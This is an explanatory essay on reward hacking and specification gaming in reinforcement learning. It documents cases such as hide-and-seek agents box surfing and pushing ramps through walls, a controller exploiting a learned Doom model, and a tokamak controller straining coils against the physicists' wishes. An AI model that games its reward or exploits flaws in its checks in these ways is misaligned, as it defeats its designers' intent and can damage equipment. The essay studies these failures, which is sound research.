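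Dharna and colleagues didn't work out how the adversary told the players apart. The two players may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position and speed were enough to identify the player. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise. They report no fix. One option would be to make the adversary choose its disturbances before the attempt and apply the same ones to both players.

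### The cheetah on its back

Irpan shows a recording of HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged simulated runner whose task is to move forward as fast as possible, lying on its back and pushing itself along. He argues that this isn't a reward hack, though it looks like one, because running on its feet would have scored higher. He reserves the term for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended behaviour.

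He guesses that the agent learned this in stages. During random movement, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the agent learned to fall forward every time. Then one strong push produced a backflip and a little more reward, so it learned to backflip too. By then it was regularly landing on its back, and wriggling forward from there was probably easier to learn than getting up and running. Each change raised the return, but together they led to a poor local optimum.

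Another of his failed runs was on Reacher, the two-joint arm. The network's random starting weights produced torques near the maximum in one direction or the other, so the arm spun very fast. The agent would have had to try several braking actions in a row to find anything better, and in this run it never did.

A better reward would not necessarily help in either case, because the intended behaviour already earns more reward, but training again with a different random seed might. Irpan ran the same program ten times on Pendulum, an even simpler balancing task, changing only the random seed. Seven runs worked and three failed. A video of strange behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faulty reward until somebody compares its score with that of the intended behaviour.

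### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of simple round agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, among walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The reward was hard to fault. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. The agents moved by applying forces to themselves in fixed increments, so this isn't strictly continuous control, but the exploits depended on the same kind of simulated physics.

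In the first versions of the hide-and-seek simulation, the playing field had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and kept running backwards. This earned the full reward because the seekers couldn't see them. Children playing hide-and-seek know without being told that they shouldn't leave the neighbourhood, but the simulation had no rule against it. The researchers added walls around the field and a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, enough to cancel the reward from ten steps of successful hiding.

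The teams then drove each other to new strategies. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the field and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games, the seekers were taking a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding it across the field to the shelter, a technique the researchers called box surfing.

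The simulated agents have no legs, and their movement action applies a force directly to their bodies, even when they aren't touching the ground. Grabbing an object ties the agent to it, so when an agent on top of a box grabs the box and moves, the force carries both along. A real person couldn't travel this way, because someone who stands on a box and pulls at it pushes back on it just as hard with their feet, and the two forces cancel. People have to push against the ground to move along.

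MuJoCo may well have calculated the surfing motion correctly. The flaw was in how the environment turned actions into forces, so making the force depend on contact with the ground would have stopped the surfing, while a more accurate contact model would not. Baker and colleagues left the flaw in place, and the hiders learned to counter the surfing by locking every box before building a shelter. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do this, so the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence.

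According to OpenAI's post on the project, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the hiders also put a ramp out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall. Here the engine's contact physics was at fault. MuJoCo's soft contacts let bodies overlap slightly, which is probably how a strong push could force the ramp through. Packt Hub, a technology news site, adds that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at a suitable angle.

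Locking a ramp and pushing it through a wall have the same effect on the game and earn the same reward, but Baker and colleagues welcomed the first as tool use and listed the second among the unwanted behaviours. The score was also a poor guide to new strategies in general. The researchers also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. Box surfing appeared in these figures only as a slight increase in box movement, which on its own would hardly have shown that seekers were riding boxes across the field.

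### Loose tables and missing rules

The playing field without an edge is an example of a constraint that designers took for granted. Irpan heard of a similar case from a friend, who was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and nobody had fixed the table to the floor. The policy learned to hit the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target moved with it and happened to land next to the end of the arm. A 2018 report on FetchPush, a standard task in which an arm has to push a block to a target, describes an arm that moved the table instead of the block. Anchoring the table would prevent both behaviors.

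Irpan also heard about a simulated hand that was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and was rewarded for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail in without the hammer. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the next policy picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan finds these stories plausible but stresses that they are second-hand and that he hasn't seen videos of the behaviour.

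The humanoid that glided on its hips is better documented, because Batra and colleagues, who trained it, described it directly to Dharna and colleagues. The usual task is to walk forward as fast as possible, and the episode ends if the torso drops too low. Ending the episode then saves computing time and makes learning easier. Otherwise, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor, losing reward for wasted effort. The algorithm evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it, so the thrashing would lower its estimate of the good steps.

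Batra and colleagues removed the termination condition to see what their algorithm, PPGA, would do. PPGA collects gaits that differ in the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The researchers had thought 0 was impossible for a robot that has to move forward. Without the condition, the humanoid immediately fell over, held its torso and hands in the air and propelled itself with its hips, and both feet scored close to 0.

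The mistaken assumption was about the measurement, which covers only the feet, although a body can stay on the ground without using them. Removing the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell only exposed this error. Christiano and colleagues had already noticed how much information such rules give an agent about its task. They wanted their agents to learn from human judgements alone, so they replaced these rules with penalties that the agents had to learn about.

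In 2015, Cully and colleagues had already found a similar gait for a six-legged robot using a different kind of search, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to a collection of candidate solutions and keep the successful ones. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each kind, so it ends up with many different behaviours. In one of them, the robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground.

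Dharna and colleagues give another example of the same trick appearing in both evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, including their bodies, and selected those whose centre of mass moved fastest horizontally. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Taller towers reach higher average speeds when they fall. If one tower is four times as tall as another of the same shape, its centre of mass travels four times as far in twice the time, so its average speed is twice as high. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related bodies in a two-dimensional simulator. Since such different algorithms arrive at the same solutions, the shared task is a more likely cause than a peculiarity of one algorithm.

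### Training inside a learned simulator

People wrote the rules of all the simulators described so far, but a simulator can also be a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. Such a network is often much faster than a physics engine, but it can make stranger mistakes.

The standard example comes from the video game Doom rather than a robot. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress the game's images and another to predict how the compressed images would change. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation of the game, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the controller scored well at first because it had found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear,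 though neither move works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why a controller can exploit a learned model. First, the controller could read the internal state of the predicting network, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Second, a learned model is reliable only in situations similar to its recordings. A policy that moves into unfamiliar situations can find places where the model wrongly predicts a good result, and training then reinforces the moves that lead there.

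The second reason applies equally to a robot that trains in a learned model of its own body, and it makes this flaw harder to locate than box surfing. A programmer can find the line of code that applies a force in mid-air, but a learned model's errors are spread over all the situations its recordings miss. One response is to run the policy in the real environment, record where it goes and retrain the model on the new data, although the next policy may then find a different gap.

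### How researchers collected the stories

Many such stories used to circulate only in conversation. Lehman and colleagues collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018; journal version 2020) by asking researchers in evolutionary algorithms and artificial life for contributions and making the contributors co-authors. The collection includes the six-legged robot and Sims's falling towers.

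Krakovna's list covers machine learning more widely. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples from existing lists and from people who sent in cases. Their post names a source under each recording it shows, so readers can find an earlier account, but it doesn't describe any procedure for checking entries with the experimenters.

The collection by Dharna and colleagues is a sequel to that of Lehman and colleagues, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. The sequel's 26 stories represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Ten come from public material, such as papers, posts and interviews, and 16 are new. For some of the public cases, Dharna and colleagues also wrote to the original researchers for clarification or new details. They published a call for stories on social media and in their professional networks, and wrote directly to researchers who had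 told them a good one before. They asked for first-hand accounts, and asked anyone who knew of a case from someone else's laboratory to say whom to contact. They promised contributors in the call a chance to read the paper before publication. The collection presents the researchers' own words as quotations and lists the origin of every story.

This is the most careful of the three procedures. It checks whether the people who were there agree with the account, but not whether their explanation is right, which would require rerunning the experiment with the suspected flaw removed.

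### What a story can establish

One reliable report is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. The flipped brick showed that an agent could earn the grasping reward without holding the brick, and the humanoid showed that a robot could move forward with almost no foot contact. In both cases the researchers had explicitly assumed the opposite. Designers of similar tasks can now check for the same mistakes, however rare the behaviour is.

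The explanations in these reports vary in certainty. The explanation of box surfing follows directly from the environment's rules. The explanation of the hand in front of the camera has some support, because the problem went away after a fix that let the judges estimate depth. Irpan calls his account of the cheetah a guess, and nobody established how the adversary in PAIRED recognised its opponent.

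These reports can't be used to estimate how often training produces an exploit, because they don't include how many agents people trained without anything remarkable happening. Even the original papers rarely give this number. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each version of their experiments, but don't report how many of the agents they trained along the way flipped the brick.

Experienced researchers have read similar evidence in opposite ways. Irpan writes that reward hacking is the exception and that poor local optima are much more common. Dharna and colleagues argue from the resemblance between the humanoid and the six-legged robot that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception". Neither gives a count. Two similar cases show that an exploit isn't peculiar to one algorithm, but they don't establish how many training runs end that way. Irpan's view is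 probably the better guide to what a beginner will encounter, or was in 2018, because it reflects years of watching ordinary runs fail.

The stories that people pass on are also an unusual selection. The call for contributions was for behaviour that surprised its creators, especially if it could seem unsafe, and it included a sample story as a guide to the right "surprise factor". Popov and colleagues' paper mentions three failures in a single sentence: a flipped brick, an unsuitable grip, and an arm that did not let go. Irpan retells only the flipped brick, as do Krakovna and colleagues. The other two failures are less striking on video, but they may be more typical of the trouble that shaped rewards cause.

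Finally, some details change in retelling. Krakovna and colleagues credit the story of the hand in front of the camera to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but it comes from OpenAI's post and isn't in the paper. In the method that post describes, people compare recorded clips, while Dharna and colleagues at one point describe a person judging the hand in real time. They also write that the fleeing hiders would always win, whereas according to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's account, this happened only "in rare cases" and with a box instead of a wall. Each version may be true of a different stage of the project.

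Such changes can lead a reader to the wrong fix, though they don't cast doubt on whether the behaviour occurred. Dharna and colleagues first describe box surfing as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator, then a few lines later quote the explanation about forces in mid-air. Someone who remembered only the first description might replace the physics engine, which wouldn't stop the seekers from surfing.

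## Case reports from real machines and contests with human experts

Nearly all the behaviours described so far happened in simulators, and the people who judged them had usually trained the agents themselves. Reinforcement learning agents have also controlled real machines and competed against human experts. A strategy that depends on errors in a simulator's physics fails on a real machine, but a strategy that works may still be unacceptable to people who know the machine or the sport.

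### The tokamak coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel for nuclear fusion research. Magnetic fields hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, away from its walls. The fields need constant adjustment, or the plasma drifts into the wall, loses its heat and can damage the vessel. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center describe agents that took over adjusting the fields on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high.

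Engineers normally divide the job among several controllers designed not to interfere with one another. The agent replaced them with one neural network. Ten thousand times a second, it took in 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set a voltage for each of 19 coil circuits. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) lists these as two ohmic circuits, which help drive the current through the plasma, eight coils on each side of the vessel's cross-section, and one circuit inside the vessel for vertical control.

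The reward depended mainly on the plasma. For a typical task, the designer chose a target current and 32 points for the plasma's edge to pass through. At each step, the program turned each error into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores, giving the worst ones extra weight. Each second of perfect control earned 100 points. Breaking a limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, ended the episode with a large penalty. Degrave and colleagues write that a good reward is "minimally specified", because this lets the algorithm find its own way to the goal.

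Training took one to three days in a simulator, and the finished policy then ran on the tokamak without further tuning. In one test it moved and reshaped the plasma over 0.9 seconds with a typical error of 0.75 centimetres at the edge and 0.62 kiloamperes in the current. The researchers had considered errors of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes reasonable targets.

Martin Riedmiller, who led the DeepMind team, said on the podcast TalkRL that a controller had kept the plasma stable for about two seconds. The physicists in Lausanne were in awe because they had thought this impossible. But the controller had used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to use them this way. The physicists asked the team not to run that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something.

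This solution met the reward's criteria on real hardware but was still unacceptable. Two policies that hold the plasma equally well earn the same reward, even if one strains the coils' supports. Limits on coil current wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the magnetic force on a coil depends on both its own current and the field from the plasma and the other coils. Currents that are each within their limits could still produce a harmful force. Riedmiller doesn't name the coils or explain how the strain arose, so this is only a likely mechanism.

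Accounts of the repair also differ. Riedmiller says that the team added a constraint not to use the coils "in that way", and the controller then found another policy. Dharna and colleagues write that the team removed the coils from the action space, the set of things the agent can control. This would also have ruled out legitimate uses of the coils, which a constraint need not do. The controllers in the published paper command all 19 circuits, which fits Riedmiller's version better, unless the removed coils were separate from those 19.

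The physicists objected to only some of the unusual behavior. According to Riedmiller, even the strategy they rejected gave them a physical insight. Degrave and colleagues describe two other surprises as promising. When they asked an agent only to maintain the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability that makes tall plasmas hard to control. Some controllers also sustained the plasma current with a changing mixture of ohmic and shaping coils, although conventional designs usually keep the two types of coil in strictly separate roles. Using coils outside their usual roles was welcome in one case and dangerous in another, but the reward didn't measure anything that would distinguish them.

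A hardware limit can be fairly easy to account for in training, but somebody has to notice it first. TCV's power supplies sometimes got stuck at zero output when the current in a coil changed direction and the controller requested too little voltage. The researchers added a reward term that penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage while reversing the current.

### Racing drones without a planned route

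A minimal reward leaves room for harmful strategies, but it can also produce much better control. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with two optimal control methods for flying a small four-rotor drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. In both optimal control methods, a program first plans a route and a controller then follows it.

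One of the planned methods, trajectory tracking, specifies where the drone should be at every moment. The other, contouring control, specifies a path but lets the controller adjust the timing. The learned policy had neither a path nor a timetable. At each step its reward was

previous distance to the next gate − current distance to the next gate − 0.01 × rate of rotation,

with 10 points for finishing and −10 for a collision. Flying away from a gate costs as much as flying towards it earns, so the drone can't collect points by circling, as the bicycle did. Because of discounting, quick progress earns more.

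Song and colleagues designed all three controllers with a simplified model of the drone, then tested them in that model, in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no successful laps | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
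| Real drone | no successful laps | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The method with the best lap time in the simplified model crashed the real drone immediately after launch. Its route used all the available thrust, so the drone had no power left to correct errors. Earlier researchers had made the methods that follow a planned route more reliable by flying more slowly. Trajectory tracking then took 6.12 seconds a lap, and contouring control took 5.8 seconds.

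The learned policy could have won because reinforcement learning is a better optimiser or because the policy had a better objective. Song and colleagues tested the first explanation by training a policy to follow the same precomputed trajectory as the optimal controller. The policy followed it less accurately than the controller did, so better optimisation wasn't the reason. They then trained two policies with the same learning algorithm, one to follow the trajectory and one to make progress through the gates. Both flew well in the simplified model, but only the gate-progress policy still passed every gate in the realistic simulator.

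If a weak battery reduces thrust and the drone falls behind its timed route, a controller that tries to catch up may cut a corner and hit a gate. The gate-progress policy can continue from wherever the drone is. The planned route, like the reward, was therefore a proxy for the designers' real goal, and in this task it was the worse one. But it restricted the drone to a path that people could inspect in advance, and designers lose that restriction when they replace the route with a reward.

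With a more powerful drone, the learned policy reached 108 kilometres an hour and accelerations above 12 g, and it beat the times of three professional pilots, including two international champions. It flew a shorter path than the pilots did and passed closer to the edges of the gates. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to an external motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly. The pilots had only the view from their cameras and reacted more slowly, so their wider turns may have been sensible and don't necessarily show that they overlooked a better route.

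In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) removed the external measurements. Their system, Swift, relied on a camera and motion sensors on the drone. It won 15 of 25 head-to-head races against the same three pilots, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Swift still reacted faster than the pilots, but their cameras refreshed four times as often as its own.

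Swift's advantage in tight turns is better evidence of an unfamiliar strategy. In one manoeuvre, a descending half-loop through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimises over a longer stretch of track, while people plan about one gate ahead. The pilots also turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did, even though Swift's reward included a term for keeping the gate in view. Swift presumably gained more reward by saving time than it lost by turning later.

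Swift lost ten races: four after hitting the opponent's drone, four after hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. It had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, and one who is behind can take more risks. Minimising expected time is therefore only a proxy for winning. Both goals lead to the same behaviour when a drone flies alone, but to different behaviour when it races an opponent.

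### Gran Turismo and its stewards

Opponents caused more trouble for the designers of Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that drives in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. The cars are simulated, but expert drivers raced against the agent and human referees judged its conduct. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent, which controls steering and acceleration ten times a second. Its reward for driving alone combined progress along the track with penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. In July 2021, it beat three top drivers, each on a different track.

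| Track | Human driver | Driver's best lap | Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

Jones told MIT Technology Review, in its article *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, that Sophy took corners in ways she hadn't thought of. It often put a wheel on the grass at the edge of the track and skidded into the turn. She compared this to a controlled crash and thought she could manage it perhaps one time in a hundred. Another driver, Takuma Miyazono, has tried to copy some of Sophy's lines. Both drivers considered the strategy an acceptable new solution.

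With the same reward, the agent learned to follow the car in front instead of passing it if that car was fast enough, because following earned plenty of reward for progress without the risk of colliding while overtaking. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it. As in the drone's reward, the equal penalty prevents the agent from collecting points in a loop, here by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car.

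The agent also had to avoid causing collisions. In professional races, stewards decide which driver caused a collision and whether to impose a penalty. Their rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend on context. The agent's data recorded contact between cars but not who was at fault. When Wurman and colleagues tried to build a more accurate model of blame into the reward, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive.

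Sophy lost its first team race against human drivers, in July 2021, despite being faster than all of them. MIT Technology Review reports that the agent collected penalties for reckless driving and at other times gave way unnecessarily. Miyazono said the human drivers had to hold back in corners to avoid being pushed off the road. For the October rematch, the designers penalised the agent for every collision, whoever was at fault, and added an extra penalty when it was probably to blame. They also used a larger neural network, trained the agent against a wider mixture of opponents and tested it against top drivers every week or two. Sophy's four cars won 104 points to 52, and Miyazono said they now left just enough room for another car in a corner.

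Several things changed between the two races, so the scores alone don't show how much the penalties contributed. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties in separate tests, agents became notably more aggressive. Agents also became too aggressive when they trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when they trained against aggressive opponents.

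The final reward described the rules less accurately in one respect, since it punished the agent for collisions that other drivers caused. It still led to more acceptable driving than the attempts to model blame, probably because a detailed rule creates boundaries between punished and unpunished contact, and an agent can learn to drive right up to them. A penalty for all contact leaves a margin, but the agent may sometimes give way when it has the right to the corner.

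### A forbidden attack in simulated air combat

The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 led to a dispute about which rules should apply. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised this contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighter jets. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It relied heavily on flying almost straight at its opponent and firing its gun as the two aircraft closed.

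Air Force training rules forbid human pilots from making such head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. Critics therefore doubted that the result showed much about skill in air combat. Others replied that the rule exists to protect pilots in training and that an enemy wouldn't have to obey it. The agent also had exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft's sensors wouldn't provide.

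Both arguments can be right because they assume different purposes. The head-on attack is as unacceptable in a training partner as the strain on the coils is in the tokamak. It might be a useful tactic for a combat aircraft, but the simulation was poor evidence for that because no lives or aircraft were at risk. Even if the attack scores hits, a pilot or commander might not accept the risk of a collision.

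### What a test on hardware can miss

On a real machine, mistakes in a simulator's physics no longer help the policy. The hiders in the simulated game of hide-and-seek could push a ramp through a wall, but a real drone that relies on thrust it doesn't have will crash. Riedmiller told TalkRL that his team had worried the agent might find a solution that worked only in the simulator. They used rewards and termination conditions to keep it away from situations that the simulator represented badly. Kaufmann and colleagues instead corrected their simulator with measurements from about 50 seconds of real flight. In their simulated tests with realistic errors, Swift finished its laps, while three comparison methods without these corrections couldn't complete a single lap.

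Success on hardware is therefore strong evidence that a strategy doesn't depend on a large simulator error, but weaker evidence that the strategy is safe to repeat. Experiments on TCV usually lasted one or two seconds, and Riedmiller says that the team usually learned only whether the controller worked. Strain that might break a part after many runs wouldn't show up in such a test. The physicists objected before anything had broken because they understood the mechanics.

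The same question applies to later fusion experiments. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller for DIII-D, a mid-sized tokamak, that reached its targets in the first experiment without additional tuning and kept control during sudden disturbances. This is good evidence that the policy transferred from simulation to the machine, but the controller that strained TCV also reached its plasma targets. Assessing wear would require measurements of forces, vibration or damage over many runs.

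Physical safeguards can cover some of what the reward leaves out. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers may still lose control of the plasma, and recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown for tokamaks that can't tolerate this. But designers also have to decide what these safeguards should monitor. A shutdown that responded only to the plasma's behaviour would have let the strain on the coils continue.

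Real hardware can also offer shortcuts that a simulator wouldn't. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to wire up transistors on a physical circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, to run at 25,000 cycles per second. The score rewarded a strong output, the right frequency and a steady rhythm, which the program checked over two milliseconds. One circuit scored almost perfectly by using the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers.

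The experiment used real physics, so a more realistic environment couldn't have prevented the exploit. The fault was in the score, which counted a signal from an outside source as long as it looked steady for two milliseconds. Bird and Layzell discovered the problem when they saw the output's frequency fluctuating rapidly on an oscilloscope.

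## Experiments comparing sparse and dense rewards

Popov and colleagues couldn't teach an arm to stack bricks until they added rewards for reaching and grasping, and the arm then exploited the reward for grasping. Some researchers conclude that designers should reward only the finished task wherever possible. In *Learning by Playing* (2018), Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues argue that a shaped reward inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find, while an agent with a sparse reward "can discover novel and potentially preferable solutions".

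Testing whether reward density affects an agent's solution requires training the same agent on the same task with sparse and dense rewards, then comparing how it moves as well as how often it succeeds. Few experiments isolate this effect, because changing the reward density often also means changing the algorithm or the rule for ending episodes, and either can change the solution.

### Three rewards for Reacher

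Vasan and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the reward by using the same algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and the same settings on dense, sparse and minimum-time versions of Reacher. They ran the algorithm 30 times for each reward, on an easy task and on a hard one with a smaller target.

The arms learned fastest with the dense reward, a little more slowly with the sparse one, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, where learning also varied most from run to run. Vasan and colleagues then tested each finished policy in 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. The minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed at the target longer, even though their training episodes had ended on arrival and so never rewarded staying.

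Vasan and colleagues also scored each kind of policy on the rewards it hadn't trained on. On the dense reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well as the dense-trained ones on the easy task and better on the hard one. But the dense-trained and sparse-trained arms both did badly on the minimum-time task because they struggled to slow almost to a stop at the target.

A policy that maximised the dense return couldn't score lower on it than another policy, so the dense-trained arms hadn't learned the best behaviour for their own reward. They also had an incentive to reach the target quickly, because they trained with γ = 0.99. Arriving late lowers the return only a little without discounting, but under this discount, reaching the target and staying there for ever is worth 100 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67, after 40 steps and about 45 after 80.

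The rule for ending episodes is a likelier cause. Dense and sparse episodes last 1,000 steps, so an arm that reaches the target after 50 steps spends the other 950 there, and only 5% of its experience is of reaching the target. A minimum-time episode ends on arrival, so all of it is spent reaching the target. Vasan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results fit it. The cleanest test of density in their experiments compares the dense and sparse versions, which differ only in the reward outside the target. Scored on the sparse reward, the sparse-trained policies did as well as the dense-trained ones or slightly better. The minimum-time policies did much better than both, but they were also trained with a different rule for ending episodes.

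The advantage also shrank on real robots. Vasan and colleagues compared minimum-time and dense rewards on two robot arms, a UR5 and a Franka, which had to bring a target into close view of a camera. The dense reward counted the red pixels in the image, giving more weight to those near the centre. The minimum-time policies stayed on target longer but got there only slightly sooner. The dense reward, cameras and robot bodies all differ from those in Reacher, so it's hard to say why the threefold difference disappeared.

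### Slow arms and high jumps

A sparse reward can also make an arm slower. In *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives*, Otto, Celik and colleagues (2022) wanted the arm in their five-joint version of Reacher to be at its target at the end of a fixed period and to use little energy on the way. Both of their rewards subtract the squared torques at every step. The dense reward also subtracts the distance to the target at every step. The sparse reward subtracts 200 times the distance at the last step only, and adds a penalty if the joints are still moving then.

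With the dense reward, the arm moved quickly to the target and stayed there, since every step away from the target lowered the reward. With the sparse reward, it moved slowly and smoothly and arrived just before the episode ended. It achieved similar precision with about a hundredth of the energy, which Otto and colleagues measured as the sum of the squared control actions. In another task, where a seven-joint arm had to push a box to a given position and turn it to a given angle, the sparse reward cut the energy to about a tenth.

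Simple mechanics can account for reductions of this size. Turning a frictionless joint through a fixed angle in time T requires torque proportional to 1/T². The squared torque summed over the movement is then proportional to T × 1/T⁴ = 1/T³. Taking twice as long therefore reduces this total to an eighth, and taking five times as long reduces it to 1/125.

In Vasan and colleagues' experiments, the dense reward produced arms that were slower than the designers wanted, but in these it produced faster ones than they wanted, so density alone doesn't determine the speed. A distance penalty at every step penalizes taking longer, which helps a designer who wants speed but harms one who wants economy. The minimum-time reward also penalizes taking longer, while a reward for the final position doesn't.

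However, Otto and colleagues changed more than the reward. They mainly compare PPO trained on the dense reward with their own method trained on the sparse one. PPO, a standard algorithm, chooses an action at every step, while their method chooses the shape of the whole movement at the start and a simple controller then follows it. Their method tends to produce smooth, efficient movements under any reward, so some of the gain in efficiency may come from the method. They couldn't train PPO on the sparse reward for comparison, because it then didn't reach the target consistently.

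Otto and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards using their own method on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Average success fell when they kept only the reward from the final step of each episode, but the method still solved half of the tasks every time, more than PPO did with the full dense reward. They report that the tasks the method did poorly on all had intermediate goals, such as picking up an object before placing it somewhere.

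The jumping task used by Otto and colleagues is a clearer example of an agent repeatedly collecting a dense reward. A one-legged robot, the hopper, had to jump as high as possible and land on a target. The researchers rewarded their method for the greatest height reached in the episode, and rewarded PPO and other step-based algorithms for the current height at every step. They had tuned this per-step reward extensively to produce the highest jump. PPO still jumped repeatedly, while their method gathered energy for a single jump that was about 20 centimetres higher.

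The repeated jumps make sense as a way to maximise the sum of heights. In free flight, a body's average height above its starting point is two thirds of its peak height. A jump of 50 centimetres lasts about 0.64 seconds and adds about 0.21 metre-seconds to the sum, while a jump of 70 centimetres lasts about 0.76 seconds and adds about 0.35. Two of the lower jumps therefore add more than one of the higher ones, and an episode has time for several. Replacing the sum with the maximum removes this incentive, but other algorithms trained on the maximum still failed to jump well reliably.

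### Running and scooting

Agents can also find unwanted solutions when the reward is dense. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) rewarded two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, only for forward speed. This reward was dense but did not take posture into account, and both robots ended up scooting along the ground.

The usual remedy is an extra reward for keeping the torso up. Shah and colleagues instead added an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own situation rather than on a particular task. It is high when a small disturbance would grow quickly if uncorrected, so it is higher for a standing robot than for one lying on the floor.

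At each step, the simulator computes a matrix J, which describes how a small change in the present state would alter the next one. The intrinsic reward is

ln det(S + JᵀJ),

where S is a matrix that summarises the earlier steps. If the state is a single number, J and S are single numbers too, and S becomes S/(S + J²) after each step. Suppose every disturbance doubles in size from one step to the next, so J = 2. S then shrinks towards zero and the reward approaches ln 4, or about 1.39 per step. If disturbances halve instead, S settles at 0.75 and the reward at ln(0.75 + 0.25) = 0. The agent therefore earns more for balancing somewhere unstable than for resting somewhere safe.

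Shah and colleagues first trained the robots on the intrinsic reward alone until the robots stayed upright, then gradually added the reward for speed. For comparison, they trained other robots on the full hand-designed reward for each task. They also tried several older intrinsic rewards, including APT, which encourages an agent to visit many different states. They removed APT when the training for speed began.

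| Training | Hopper: speed | Hopper: torso height | Walker: speed | Walker: torso height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.77 m/s | 0.33 m | 4.41 m/s | 0.46 m |
| APT first, then speed only | 1.63 m/s | 0.23 m | 3.38 m/s | 0.47 m |
| New intrinsic reward and speed | 1.47 m/s | 0.73 m | 4.53 m/s | 1.19 m |
| Hand-designed reward | 1.04 m/s | 0.79 m | 6.07 m/s | 1.13 m |

For the walker, scooting was a poor local optimum, as wriggling along on its back was for the cheetah. The hand-designed reward led to an upright run at 6.07 metres per second, so the walker could have earned far more from the speed reward by running. The hopper's fastest policy on average, however, was to scoot with its torso 23 centimetres above the ground. The speeds vary enough between runs that this could be chance, but a better optimiser might just have found a faster way to scoot.

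Both robots had a dense reward throughout, so these results concern the reward's terms, not its density. Shah and colleagues kept the new intrinsic reward while training the robots for speed but removed the older ones. The robots might have needed that continuing reward to stay upright, or starting upright might have been enough.

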